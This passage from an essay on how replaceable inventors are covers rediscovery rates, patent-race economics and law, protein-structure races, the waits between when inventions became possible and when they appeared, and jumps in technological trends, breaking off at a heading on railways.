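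Clancy also roughly estimates how often people later reinvent patented inventions. Examiners cited about 14% of 1.4 million US patents issued between 1999 and 2007 when rejecting applications filed between 2008 and 2017 as not new. But applicants can often get past such a rejection by narrowing their claims. In another large set of applications, 56% met such a rejection at some point and 32% never became patents. Even if every failure was for lack of novelty, only 57% (32/56) of the applications that met such a rejection failed. Since 57% of 14% is 8%, at most about 8% of patents had a close match of this kind over a decade, or roughly 0.8% a year.

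The 8% is an upper limit on the reinventions that ended in a failed application, not on how many there would have been without the original patents. It leaves out anyone who found the patent in the records and stopped. It may also include people who saw the patented invention, changed it slightly and tried to patent the result. Clancy therefore does not put much weight on the number.

He has two further reservations about the main calculation. First, the yearly chance that an idea is found again may not be constant. It may rise as others fill in the surrounding knowledge, or fall as they move on to other subjects, as scientists did when the First World War cut them off from colleagues on the other side. Second, the calculation treats all ideas alike. This reservation matters more because it explains why the lists of famous inventions look so different.

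### Why famous inventions have more twins

At a rate of 2.5% a year, 38% of inventions would have a second inventor after about 19 years. By then, anyone likely to come up with the same invention would usually have heard of the first one. So the major inventions in Potter's count were probably found again at a higher rate than the ideas in ordinary papers and patents are.

Several findings suggest that ordinary ideas are found again less often than valuable ones. In Hill and Stein's data, papers on proteins that teams had raced to solve received an average of 26.2 citations in the five years after publication, compared with 17.2 for papers on other proteins. Hagstrom reported in *Competition in Science* (1974) that scientists whose work was cited more often were more likely to have lost a race. Clancy reviews evidence that patent examiners used valuable patents more often than ordinary ones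 to block later applications, but valuable patents also attract more imitators, so some of the blocked applications may have been imitations.

Citations accumulate after a discovery, so they do not show what rivals thought of the problem beforehand. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) instead estimates each protein's potential from facts available before anyone started on it, such as how many papers already existed about it and whether it occurs in humans. Proteins with higher estimated potential attracted more competition. According to Clancy, the most popular group of similar proteins in the paper's main data had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group.

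Hill and Stein also found that scientists completed the more promising structures faster but at lower quality. So if the winner of a race had not been competing, the remaining team might have taken longer than it did and produced a better structure.

If an important idea has a 10% chance of being rediscovered each year, the probability that it is still missing after twenty years falls to 12%. Clancy concludes that there is a lot of redundancy in the most important ideas but not in the details. An average can hide this difference. Suppose 5% of ideas are on crowded problems, where rediscoveries arrive at a rate of 0.4 a year, and the other 95% are on quiet ones, where the rate is 0.005. The average rate is 0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.005, or about 0.025, in the middle of Clancy's range.

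| | Crowded 5% | Quiet 95% | All ideas together | If every idea had the average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found again within 1 year | 33% | 0.5% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| Found again within 10 years | 98% | 5% | 10% | 22% |
| Found again within 20 years | over 99.9% | 10% | 14% | 39% |
| Expected delay | 2.5 years | 200 years | 190 years | 40 years |

After one year, the mixture is hard to distinguish from a single rate for every idea. After twenty years, assuming a single rate gives badly wrong predictions for both groups. It also overestimates the chance that an idea picked at random has been found again, because the crowded problems raise the average rate but account for only a twentieth of the ideas. Nearly four-fifths of the ideas found again in the first year come from the crowded group, much as low apples made up most of the multiples in the orchard example.

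The mixture is also relevant to Clancy's worry about a constant rate. After ten years, almost all the ideas not yet found are quiet ones, so the average arrival rate among the remaining ideas has dropped from 0.025 to about 0.005, even though no single idea has become harder to find.

When assessing a claim about a particular invention, the rate at which similar inventions were found again is much more useful than the overall average. The comparison group should consist of problems that looked about as promising at the time and had about as many capable people working on them. Choosing this group can be the hardest part. In the 1870s many people were trying to improve the telegraph but few were trying to transmit the voice, so a historian who compares the telephone with other improvements to the telegraph will probably make Bell look more replaceable than one who compares it with other neglected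 uses of electricity.

### Ideas that did not look important

A discovery's importance attracts rivals only if people can see it in advance. Clancy thinks the most fragile discoveries are those that are "important in retrospect but not in prospect". Few people look for them, so if one researcher gives up, it may be a long time before anyone else succeeds. When such a discovery turns out to be valuable, its discoverer may have made an unusually large difference. For two discoveries of equal yearly value, the expected contribution is 80 times larger for one from the quiet group above than for one from the crowded group.

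That ratio depends on an expected delay of 200 years, which requires the idea to stay neglected throughout. Usually something would raise the arrival rate before then, such as a neighbouring discovery that makes the idea look promising or a new instrument that makes it easy to stumble on. Mendel's work is on the Ogburn and Thomas list only because other people later reached the same results, so his case cannot show how long neglected ideas usually take to be found again.

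None of the five studies gives a separate rate for discoveries of this kind. The protein records could provide one if researchers picked out structures with low predicted citations and high actual ones, then counted how many had a second team close behind. Choosing cases from history books is less reliable, because once an idea is famous, people can easily forget that its importance was once obscure, and admirers can easily exaggerate how obscure it was. Better evidence would date from before the discovery, such as the number of people working on the problem and what they expected to gain from solving it.

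## Patent races and the law on near-simultaneous invention

The economics of patent races also focuses on how many teams are working on a problem and what each expects to gain. In a patent race, two or more teams work on the same invention, and the first to succeed or to file gets an exclusive right to it. These rivals are known to exist, whereas Merton had to guess whether his singletons had any. But racing teams respond to each other, so removing one may change what the others do.

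### What one racer adds

Suppose that n equally good teams each succeed at a rate of h per year. Their rates add up to nh, so the first success takes 1/(nh) years on average. Without one of the teams it takes 1/((n-1)h) years. The difference is what one racer adds:

1/((n-1)h) - 1/(nh) = 1/(n(n-1)h)

In the earlier example of five teams with h = 0.1, removing one team raises the average wait from 2.0 to 2.5 years. That team had a one-in-five chance of winning the race and being credited as the inventor. Its absence causes a delay only if it would have won, in which case the others need another 2.5 years on average after the date it would have finished. The average delay across all cases is therefore a fifth of 2.5 years, or half a year.

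| Teams (h = 0.1) | Average wait, years | Average wait without one team | Expected delay | Chance that the missing team would have won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 50% |
| 3 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 1.7 | 33% |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 20% |
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 10% |

When a race grows from two teams to ten, each team's chance of winning falls by a factor of five, but its contribution falls by a factor of 45. Judging a team's impact by its chance of winning therefore greatly overrates teams in crowded races.

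The same logic applies to unequal teams. If one team has a rate of 0.3 and two others have 0.1 each, the average wait is two years. Without the strong team, the wait rises to five years, and without one of the weak teams it rises to 2.5. The strong team is three times as likely to win as a weak one, but removing it causes six times the delay.

When somebody wins, the losers are often closer to finishing than when they started, but a constant rate implies that they are not. The Leiden team in the protein race, for example, was only a week behind. If there is good evidence of how close the runner-up was, it is a better guide to the delay than the formula.

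### How the other racers respond

The formula also assumes that the remaining teams carry on as before. In economists' models, how the teams respond depends on how they pay for research.

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, modeled a race in which each firm chooses at the outset how much to spend. Spending more raises a firm's rate of success, and the first firm to succeed takes the whole prize. Each extra rival makes the money less likely to pay off, so firms with more rivals spend less. Under a mild condition, the invention still comes sooner when more firms are racing. When one firm leaves, the others therefore spend more, but not enough to make up for its absence. If the four remaining teams in the example raised their rates from 0.1 to 0.11, the average wait would be 1/0.44, or about 2.3 years, and the delay 0.3 years instead of 0.5.

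Lee and Wilde (1980), in their own *Market Structure And Innovation*, changed one assumption so that, after a fixed initial cost, firms pay for research as they go and stop as soon as anybody wins. This reverses the result about effort, so firms with more rivals spend more. A firm wastes little if the race ends early, but going slowly risks letting a rival finish first. When one firm leaves, the others spend less. If each remaining team's rate fell to 0.09, the average wait would be 2.8 years. If it fell to 0.08, the wait would be 3.1 years, and more than half of the 1.1-year delay would come from the other teams slowing down rather than from the loss of the missing team's work.

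The sizes of these responses are made up, since the models give only their direction. To see which model is closer, a historian can find out whether the rivals committed their budgets at the start or could change them along the way.

A competitor in a patent race can also delay an invention. *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation* (Thompson and Kuhn, 2017) describes some early models in which a firm with even a tiny visible lead makes its otherwise identical rivals drop out, because they have no chance of catching up. Suppose three teams could each develop a device at a rate of 0.1 per year, but two stay out because the third looks too far ahead. The average wait is ten years. Without the third team, the other two would enter and the average wait would be five years. The third team would look like an irreplaceable lone inventor, even though the device would have arrived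 sooner, on average, without it.

Complete surrender of this kind is probably rare, since many real competitors keep going until they file for a patent. But they can still slow each other by withholding results. Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, model firms that must decide whether to disclose a partial breakthrough. They find that when the reward for winning is too large, firms may hide results that would have helped everyone finish sooner.

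### Racing too early

The economist Yoram Barzel argued in *Optimal Timing of Innovations* (1968) that competition for an exclusive right can cause an invention to be made too soon.

Suppose an invention will cost $100 million whenever somebody makes it, its yearly benefit grows by 5% a year as the market grows, and everyone discounts future money at 10% a year. An inventor without rivals does best to wait until the benefit reaches $10 million a year, because before then each year of waiting saves more in interest on the cost than it loses in benefits. With rivals, somebody will make the invention as soon as the project breaks even, which happens 14 years earlier, when the benefit is only $5 million a year (5/(0.10 - 0.05) = 100). Discounted to that earlier date, the net gain from waiting would have been $25 million, all of which is lost in the race.

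If there are only two racers here, each brings the invention forward by 14 years, and removing either one would make the world $25 million better off. If there are three, removing one has no effect.

This assumes that the inventor collects the whole benefit forever. If half of it goes to customers and imitators, the race starts when the total benefit is $10 million a year, which is exactly the right time. A lone inventor would wait until it was $20 million, 14 years too late. So Barzel's argument is strongest where inventors keep most of the value they create, because racing may correct a delay where they keep little.

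### Bell and Gray

Elisha Gray filed a caveat, not a full patent application, on the same day that Bell filed his application. A caveat let an inventor with unfinished work get notice if anyone else applied for a patent in the same field. Lemley (2011) tells the story in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*. Bell knew that competitors were filing and rushed his application in before he had finished the invention. The patent office granted it three weeks later, on March 7, 1876, and he did not get a telephone to work until that month.

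In 1888 the Supreme Court upheld Bell's claim to any device that sent sounds using an electric current that varied in the same pattern as the vibrations of the air. Elisha Gray's design differed from Bell's, and his receiver worked better. Three of the seven justices dissented and called the case for another claimant, Daniel Drawbaugh, "overwhelming".

The rivalry almost certainly changed when Bell filed his patent application. There is less reason to think it changed when people first had telephones, because Bell still had to make the telephone work, and filing a few weeks earlier or later would hardly have mattered to customers.

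The coincidence of dates is also weaker evidence about Gray than it looks. He had a design by February 14, 1876, but filing dates can't establish how long he would have taken to build a good telephone, or whether he would have set aside his other work to do it. The expected delay without Bell depends on both.

### Races in the patent records

Until recently, economists had many models of patent races but very few observations of them. Thompson and Kuhn found a way to identify races in large numbers. The US patent office normally keeps an application secret for 18 months, so two firms can apply to patent the same invention without knowing about each other. The examiner of the later application rejects any claim that the earlier one already covers. Thompson and Kuhn searched about 4.2 million documents from examiners for such rejections where the two applications were filed less than 18 months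 apart.

They found that 10–11% of patents were in a race. In 2005 the share was 16% for computers, 13% for communications and 5% for biotechnology. Thompson's *How Patent Races Impact Innovation* (IPWatchdog, 2020) suggests that firms in fields like biotechnology may avoid races by buying competitors or leaving an area, because they do not want to pay for expensive medical trials and then not get a patent.

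These shares are far above the 0.02% that Clancy calculated from patent interferences, and about double the 5% of protein projects that had a rival. The main reason is probably that a single duplicated claim is enough to count as a race. In April 2005 Cardiac Pacemakers applied for a patent that included a way of identifying cardiac events, and Pacesetter did the same eight months later. The examiner rejected some of Pacesetter's claims, but both companies got patents because each had also invented things the other had not. Applicants also habitually claim more than they are granted, and examiners narrow about 72% of all patents. In some of the races, the claims may therefore overlap more than the inventions do. The method does find closely related work, since the written descriptions of the paired patents were much more alike than those of other patents in the same class. But it misses any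 race in which one side gave up before filing.

To measure what winning does, Thompson and Kuhn looked only at pairs filed within six months of each other, where they thought the order was close to chance. The hundred largest patentees in the data won about half of their races, much as if they had tossed coins. The later filer abandoned its application in 33% of cases, compared with 18% for the earlier one. (MIT Sloan (2020) announced that losers were "almost three times as likely to abandon" their inventions. This seems to come from another comparison in the paper, of 33% with about 12%, and what the losers abandoned was an application. They may have gone on using the invention.)

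When both firms got patents, the winner did 14% more follow-on research than the loser, judging by how often each firm's later patents cited its own earlier one. The loser's later work tended to move further from the original invention than the winner's, presumably to get around the winner's patent. The firms' total research spending did not differ, since large companies win and lose many races at once.

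So winning a race changes what both firms do next, as assumed in the earlier warning about Gray's conduct. But the 14% is a difference between the winner and the loser. If the winner gained what the loser gave up, the field as a whole did no more follow-on research than it would have if the other firm had won. Every firm in this comparison also had a rival, so the comparison cannot show what a firm would have done without one.

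### Speed against quality

Hill and Stein's study of protein structures comes closer to answering that last question. The scientists they study, like Barzel's inventors, have to choose when to stop. A longer project gives a better structure but leaves more time for somebody else to publish first. The most promising projects attract the most rivals, so scientists are likely to rush those the most.

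They compared structures at the 90th percentile of estimated potential with those at the 10th. The high-potential structures were 60% more likely to be in a race (a difference of 4 percentage points), and scientists finished them more than two months faster. These structures also scored about 0.7 standard deviations lower on objective measures of quality, such as how fine a detail the experiment could resolve.

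Hill and Stein tested whether quality drops for more promising proteins only because those proteins are harder to work on. They looked at structures from federally funded groups whose job was to cover as many kinds of protein as possible, and who cared much less about publishing first. Only about 20% of these groups' structures ever appeared in a journal article, compared with more than 80% of other scientists' structures. If difficulty were the whole explanation, quality should have dropped just as steeply with potential in these groups, but it dropped less. In a separate survey experiment, scientists who were led to expect more competition said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. Together, these results make a good case that competition causes at least part of the haste.

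Other scientists later redid many of the rushed structures and recovered most of the lost quality. So a rival's presence might bring the first structure forward by two months without bringing forward the first good one. Improving a structure usually takes a new experiment, which costs around $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeat work has cost $2.3–6.6 billion in total since 1971.

### Lemley's case against the sole inventor

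The evidence so far comes from ordinary patents and papers. Lemley goes much further, arguing that almost all important inventions, including the pioneering ones that people credit to a lone genius, come from two or more teams working independently at about the same time.

He supports this with many case histories. Robert Fulton was one of at least eight people who developed steamboats. The Supreme Court found that Samuel Morse and three others had invented the telegraph so close together in time that none could have helped another. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain and Max Hahn in Germany developed jet engines at roughly the same time. Robert Noyce said that if his integrated circuit had not arisen at his company, it would have arisen elsewhere "in the very near future".

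Most of the exceptions Lemley allows, such as penicillin and the adhesive on Post-it notes, began with accidents. The photocopier is the only case he accepts of one person deliberately inventing something wholly new that nobody else was close to. Chester Carlson used static electricity instead of the photographic chemistry that large companies were pursuing, decades before anyone else developed anything similar.

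"Almost all" overstates the evidence. One of the surveys behind it, the Ogburn and Thomas list, contains only multiples. In Potter's count, which did not start from multiples, only 55% of major inventions had a parallel effort of any kind. Some of Lemley's histories include independent rivals, but others show only that an inventor improved on earlier work. The Wright brothers knew about decades of research on gliders and wings, but we cannot infer from this how soon somebody else would have worked out how to control an aeroplane. Lemley himself says that the rival claimants to the laser had been working together.

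In a critique published the same year, John Howells and Ron Katznelson disputed several of the histories. The details matter because whether Edison had close rivals depends on whether one describes his invention as electric light, a light bulb, or a particular filament.

The carefully limited version of Lemley's thesis is still important for patent law. If the law rewards people for inventions that others could not have made, and others were about to make many of the most important ones, then it is rewarding the wrong people, or for the wrong reason. He also cites his own research with Christopher Cotropia, which found that 90–98% of modern patent lawsuits are against independent inventors and not copiers. (That figure says nothing about how many years apart the two inventions were.)

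### Racing as a reason for patents

Lemley suggests that patents may still be useful because they start races. An inventor who fears that a competitor will get the patent has a reason to hurry, even if the invention was coming anyway. Bell rushed to file. A correspondent warned Eli Whitney that others were making toothed cotton gins, which seems to have spurred him to apply for a patent. The Wrights and Glenn Curtiss knew they were competing to fly. But Lemley found explicit concern about a rival's patent in only a minority of his cases, and he says the theory needs more research before anyone changes the law based on it.

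Near-simultaneous invention shows that each inventor was replaceable, but it does not show that the patent was. Suppose that five teams are racing for a patent, each with a success rate of 0.1 per year, and that only one of them would have tried without it. Removing one team lengthens the average wait from two years to two and a half, while removing the patent lengthens it to ten. The patent may be the reason there are enough inventors to make each one look unnecessary.

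Whether a patent race sped up an invention depends on the case, and in theory racing also has drawbacks. In Loury's model, too many firms enter and they spend more than is good for society, because no firm counts the harm it does to its rivals' chances. In Barzel's model, competitors innovate too early, and in Hill and Stein's, they do careless work. A broad patent may also hold back improvements after the race.

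### Three legal counterfactuals

American law refuses a patent for anything that would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field. In *Graham v. John Deere* (1966), the Supreme Court explained that this rule is meant to reserve patents for inventions that nobody would have devised or disclosed "but for the inducement of a patent". This counterfactual removes the patent incentive but keeps the inventor, so it matches the ten-year comparison above, not the six-month one.

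Courts rarely try to answer that question directly. They compare the invention with earlier work and ask what a person of ordinary skill could have done. The legal scholar John Duffy has argued for taking the inducement idea seriously and protecting only inventions that would not have appeared without patents. Taken literally, that standard might exclude nearly every invention, since somebody would probably have made it within a century. A usable version has to depend on how much sooner the invention came because of the patent, and whether that was worth the years of monopoly.

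Courts treat simultaneous invention as evidence of obviousness. IPWatchdog's *Simultaneous Invention as Secondary Evidence of Obviousness* traces this to a 1925 Supreme Court case about chutes for moving wet concrete. Several groups had applied for patents on similar combinations of familiar equipment within a short time, and the court took this as "persuasive evidence" that the job needed only ordinary engineering skill. Later courts have been more careful, and hold that near-simultaneous invention is never enough by itself to show obviousness. They still consider it, however. In 2010 an appeals court gave weight to three other machines for separating stacked sheets, one from about a year after the patented machine and two from a few years before it.

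In August 2012, researchers at the University of California and their colleagues published evidence that the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 worked outside living cells. Within months, six research groups had made it work in eukaryotic cells, the kind that plants and animals have. The University of California and the Broad Institute, which held patents on this use, disputed whether the step was obvious. In 2018 the appeals court agreed that the six successes were strong evidence that people had a reason to try, but not necessarily that anyone had expected to succeed. Jennifer Doudna, one of the California inventors, had said that her team "weren't sure" it would work in such cells. The court upheld the finding that the step was not obvious.

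On these facts, losing any one of the six groups would have barely delayed the result. An invention can therefore be highly replaceable and still legally deserve a patent, because several skilled teams can all take the same gamble. The problem of shared sources also recurs here. All six groups came after the 2012 article, so their success is much weaker evidence of what would have happened without the California team.

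The third counterfactual appears in proposals to excuse independent inventors from liability for patent infringement. Independent invention is generally not a defence under current US law. In 2006, the legal scholar Samson Vermont proposed making it one for people who complete an invention before they have notice that someone else invented it first. As Lemley summarises his reasoning, a second inventor is a sign that the reward was too high, because either the invention was easier than it seemed or the reward had attracted too many people.

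The defence is attractive because nobody has to estimate an arrival rate. Suppose a monopoly is worth $100 million, and two competing sellers would earn $30 million each. An inventor with no close rival still gets $100 million, while one whose rival finishes in time gets $30 million. The reward therefore falls automatically when the inventor turns out to be replaceable.

Its weakness is that it removes much of the fear of losing that, in Lemley's theory, makes racing useful. If the second team can sell the invention too, it has less reason to hurry, and teams may be less willing to enter a crowded race. It may also increase secrecy. Kim and Poggi find that strong protection for firms that were using an invention before somebody else patented it can discourage them from disclosing what they know. A court would also have to decide who had invented independently, and the dispute between Larry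 Blake and Allergan suggests this could be difficult even when both sides kept good records.

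## How long inventions wait, and when they break a trend

Many inventions have no recorded runner-up whose progress could show how long people would otherwise have waited. A historian can still ask how long the invention had been possible before somebody made it. If it appeared within a few years of its last missing component, other people were probably close as well. If people could have made it a century earlier, the inventor may have mattered more, since nobody else had made it in all that time, or perhaps nobody had wanted it until then.

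How long an invention waits depends on the combined rate of everyone who might have made it, including the person who did. Suppose the combined rate is 0.1 per year, so the average wait is ten years. If ten equally good inventors contribute 0.01 each, removing one raises the average wait to about 11 years. If one exceptional inventor contributes 0.09 and everyone else contributes 0.01 in total, removing that inventor raises it to 100 years. A short wait is equally likely in both cases, so observing one doesn't help distinguish them.

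A single wait is also a very noisy measurement, so waits are more useful when many are analyzed together. If the yearly chance of invention is constant, a ten-year wait would fall within the middle 90% of outcomes for any average wait from about 3 to 195 years.

### Dating 190 inventions

In a 2026 study on Construction Physics, Brian Potter, who made the count of multiples described earlier, estimated how long inventions waited. He used Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic language model, to estimate when someone could first have built each of 190 inventions. It gave two dates for 166 of them, an earliest plausible date and a more conservative "straightforward" one. The earliest plausible date was within 50 years of the actual invention in 64% of cases, and the straightforward date in 90%. More than half of the straightforward dates were within ten years of the invention, and waits were shorter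 after 1900.

The economist Alex Tabarrok discusses the results in Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026), using the aeroplane as an example. Powered flight needed an engine that was powerful for its weight. Such engines existed from about 1880, which makes the late 1880s the earliest feasible date. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, about fifteen years later. Tabarrok finds it reassuring that most useful technologies arrive fairly soon after they become possible. Among the exceptions, the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete came very late, and the Jacquard loom and canning came quite late.

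An invention is "possible" here once the necessary parts exist, even if nobody knows how to put them together. Someone with a good engine still had to work out how to keep an aeroplane steady in a turn. The fifteen years include time spent on such problems, but we can't tell from them whether the Wrights' rivals needed another two years or another twenty.

The estimated average wait depends heavily on which of the two dates is used. Assuming every invention had the same constant rate of appearing, the average wait would be 49 years if 64% appeared within 50 years, but 22 years if 90% did. Even with the second date, waits varied more than a single rate would predict. With an average wait of 22 years, only 37% of inventions should have appeared within ten years, but more than half did. The list probably mixes many inventions that people made quickly with a few that they neglected for a long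 time, like the crowded and quiet problems described earlier.

The 24 inventions without dates may also have been unusual. If all of them had waited more than 50 years, the 90% would fall to 79% and the 64% to 56%.

A list of completed inventions also makes waits look too short, because it leaves out inventions that are possible but not yet made. Suppose the number of inventions that become possible each year grows by 3% a year, and inventors make 2% of the remaining ones each year. The true average wait is 50 years. But recent possibilities always outnumber old ones, so the average wait among the inventions made in any given year is only 1/(0.02 + 0.03), or 20 years. Faster growth in possibilities could therefore make waits seem to shorten after 1900 even if inventors had become no quicker at exploiting them.

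A language model estimated when each invention became possible, and its dates may be wrong. Potter published the full prompt and the output for every invention, so anybody who knows the history of canning, for example, can check that entry. But the model's knowledge comes largely from written history, which mostly describes the route inventors took. The model may therefore treat a component as necessary when another would have worked, and give too late a date. It may also overlook a mundane but necessary part and give too early a date. If the errors are mostly in the same direction, averaging over 166 inventions will not remove them.

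### When a delay needs explaining

Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, once described the first forerunner of the bicycle as made of wood with iron tyres, both ancient technologies. A reader pointed out that it reportedly also had brass ball bearings, which were much newer and may have been essential for reducing friction. In *Epistemic standards for “Why did it take so long to invent X?”*, on his blog The Roots of Progress, Crawford concludes that anyone who thinks an invention could have come much earlier has to examine every part, material and manufacturing process.

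Crawford considers the computer, by contrast, a model case of an invention that could not have come earlier. Demand was strong, and several people had built slower machines. ENIAC, completed in 1945, used vacuum tubes instead of magnetic relays and was about 600 times faster at division than the Harvard Mark I, an electromechanical predecessor. He is therefore confident that nobody could have built a practical computer before the vacuum tube amplifier of 1907. He is less sure whether it also had to wait for more reliable tubes, so the length of the wait is uncertain even here.

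In Crawford's general model, from The Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?*, the wait for an invention is counted from when it becomes both technically possible and marketable. Technical possibility depends on scientific knowledge, components, materials and manufacturing methods. An invention is marketable when somebody can make it at a price that people will pay. It still takes time after that, because someone has to have the idea, be free to work on it, find money and discard the versions that fail. The wait should be shorter when more people are doing research, news travels faster and the market is larger, and longer when there is a taboo against the invention.

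On this basis, Crawford is unsurprised by waits of many years for recent inventions, several decades for those of the 18th and 19th centuries, and centuries for earlier ones. He considers it normal that more than fifty years passed between Thomas Newcomen's steam engine and James Watt's. He also thinks the late arrival of wheeled suitcases needs little explanation, since the market was small.

An invention can seem long overdue if we overlook what it needed to be useful. Hero of Alexandria described a small device spun by steam in the first century, but it could not have drained a mine. Watt's engine produced a quarter of a million times more torque, according to one analysis that Crawford cites. So we can't conclude from Hero's device that the steam engine came about 1,600 years late. Similarly, Crawford was surprised that navies did not signal with flags until the late 1700s, but then he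 learned that sailors needed telescopes to make out the flags.

Crawford says he can't immediately think of a gap that his model fails to explain. This is a weakness as well as a strength, because the model has so many factors that a historian can use it to explain almost any delay. The model is more useful if the historian estimates the market and the number of capable people before looking up when the invention arrived.

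The flying shuttle is a harder case. In 1733 John Kay added two wooden boxes and a string to the loom, so that a weaver could jerk the shuttle across instead of passing it from hand to hand. The historian Anton Howes points out in *Is innovation in human nature* that people had been weaving for some five thousand years by then, and that wool had been England's main industry since the Middle Ages. Kay needed no new science and had no special incentive. Howes thinks that most people never consider improving what they do, and that those who do have usually picked up the habit from other innovators.

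A long wait before an invention is good evidence that it would have taken a long time without its inventor only if the conditions that caused the wait still held when it was made. Nobody made the flying shuttle in five thousand years of weaving before Kay, but on Howes's account those weavers had never met an innovator. By 1733 the habit of improvement was spreading in Britain, so the rate of invention may already have been much higher, and someone else might have made the shuttle much sooner than the long wait suggests.

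### Measuring a jump in years

A break in a trend can also suggest how much an inventor sped up progress. If bridges have been getting longer by a metre a year and a new one is 200 metres longer than the last, its designer seems to have brought that length forward by two centuries.

The research group AI Impacts looked for such jumps to help judge whether artificial intelligence is likely to advance suddenly. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year, and a new version reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken a hundred years at the earlier rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years. The group called a jump large if it was at least a hundred years, and robust if a researcher judged that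 it clearly departed from an established trend.

The 38 trends contained 88 jumps of ten years or more, of which 39 were large. Of the large jumps, 14 were also robust. These 14 came from ten events and occurred in 12 of the trends, or 32%. This share is at best an upper limit for technology in general, because the researchers picked trends they thought likely to contain jumps. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites the study as evidence that large jumps are rare in fields where people are trying hard to improve the thing being measured.

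The size of a jump depends on how one draws the earlier trend. The Great Eastern, an enormous steamship that began sailing in 1859, was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ships had been growing exponentially. It was only 11 to 13 years ahead if their growth had followed a hyperbola, which fits the record of British warships better.

The choice of metric matters at least as much. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, increased the speed of sending a short message by the equivalent of 2,085 years of progress at the earlier rate. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words. Katja Grace, one of the study's researchers, notes in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) that a ship would have been faster for a message of more than about 1,400 words. Broader measures usually look smoother. *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling* (2016)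 cites several studies that found whole areas of technology improved steadily and exponentially over the long run, without clear evidence of dramatic jumps.

Jumps were also much more common in features such as the size of a ship than in measures closer to what people wanted. In 1918 the German army's Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles high, when the previous record that AI Impacts knew of was about one mile. The gun was inaccurate and carried a small payload. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time but not worth building. If so, its designers were responding to an unusual demand rather than solving a problem that had defeated everyone else.

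Conversely, some famous inventions barely disturbed a trend. Penicillin did not put progress in reducing American syphilis deaths even ten years ahead of the earlier trend, partly because an older drug already worked, though it was much more unpleasant to take. AlexNet, a 2012 neural network that made important progress in labelling images, was only a few years ahead of a short earlier trend. These cases suggest that the next-best alternatives were good or improving quickly. But a smooth trend does not prove that its contributors were replaceable, since it may have been smooth only because each of them delivered on time.

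### Big jumps with close rivals

When an invention puts a technology a hundred years ahead of its previous trend, this suggests that the advance would have come a hundred years later without the inventor only if the old trend would have continued. Often it would not have, because rivals were already working on the new technology.

In June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in a converted bomber, at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts estimates that the speed of carrying a military payload across the Atlantic jumped by the equivalent of 351 years of progress at the previous rate. According to Grace, the jump was so large because aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but none of that progress counted until one could fly far enough to cross. With enough range, the Wright Flyer's top speed of 30 miles an hour would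 have put it only about six years ahead of the ships in 1903.

Without Alcock and Brown, the delay would probably have been weeks or months, rather than the 351 years ships would have needed to catch up. A newspaper was offering a £10,000 prize, another British crew had come down in the sea on an attempt in May, and a third team was finishing its tests in Newfoundland when the two men took off. A short delay does not rule out a trajectory effect, however. A British airship crossed the Atlantic both ways that July, and we cannot tell from the timing of the two feats which kind of aircraft would have come to dominate long-distance travel if a few key people had been missing.

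The telegraph cable may be the reverse case, in which one person greatly affected when the jump came but had little effect on its size. The 1858 cable failed after about a month, and the next working one took eight years, mostly for lack of support. Cyrus Field led all five attempts and kept raising money after the failures. Grace thinks he may have brought fast communication forward by years. But if someone else had laid the first cable ten years later, the jump would have been about as large, because messages would still have been going by ship.

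The history of superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, includes both a large jump and a smaller one that may have mattered more. In early 1987, groups in Houston and Huntsville, Alabama, found a compound of yttrium, barium, copper and oxygen that superconducted at up to 93 kelvin. The record at ordinary pressure had recently been about 35 kelvin. At the earlier rate of 0.41 kelvin a year, that increase would have taken about 140 years.

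*Physics Today* reported the events that April in *Superconductivity seen above the boiling point of nitrogen*. The discoverers announced their result on February 16 without revealing the compound. A Tokyo researcher announced superconductivity at a similar temperature on February 21, and a Chinese newspaper reported a yttrium compound on February 25. The same day, researchers at Bellcore, an American telephone laboratory, found that two samples they had made on January 3 superconducted at 91 kelvin. They had set the material aside after a misleading magnetic test and measured it again only because of the Chinese report.

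These rivals could all have heard that 90 kelvin was possible, so the gap of a few days underestimates how long the discovery would have taken without the first team, though the Chinese Academy of Sciences says its physicists made it independently. The previous step provides better evidence. By the end of 1986, laboratories in Tokyo, Beijing and New Jersey had separately reported that replacing barium with strontium in the previous record-holder raised the temperature at which it superconducts. With so many people swapping elements in the same family of materials, someone else would probably have found the yttrium compound in months, or at most a few years.

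Researchers had become interested in that family because of a 1986 discovery by Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller at IBM in Zurich, which was a jump of only 26 years. According to *Hole-Doped Cuprate High Temperature Superconductors* (Chu, Deng and Lv, 2015), most physicists expected oxides to be insulators, and the worldwide search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures was dwindling. Two chemists had studied the same mixture of elements in 1984, but they heated it to a temperature at which the superconducting form does not appear. Three groups, including Chu's own in Houston, had kept looking at oxides, so somebody else might have made the discovery within a few years. But far fewer people were looking than in early 1987, so the expected delay without Bednorz and Müller was probably longer than the delay without the discoverers of the 140-year jump.

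## Economic histories with one technology taken away

A break in a trend can show how much a technology improved on its predecessors, but not how much poorer people would have been without it. Economic historians have tried to estimate that by imagining an economy without one technology. The best-known attempt is Robert Fogel's *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964). Later economists have revisited his question, and the answers range from a few per cent of national product (the value of everything a country produces in a year) to more than a quarter. Most of the difference comes from a few assumptions.

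### The claim that railways were indispensable

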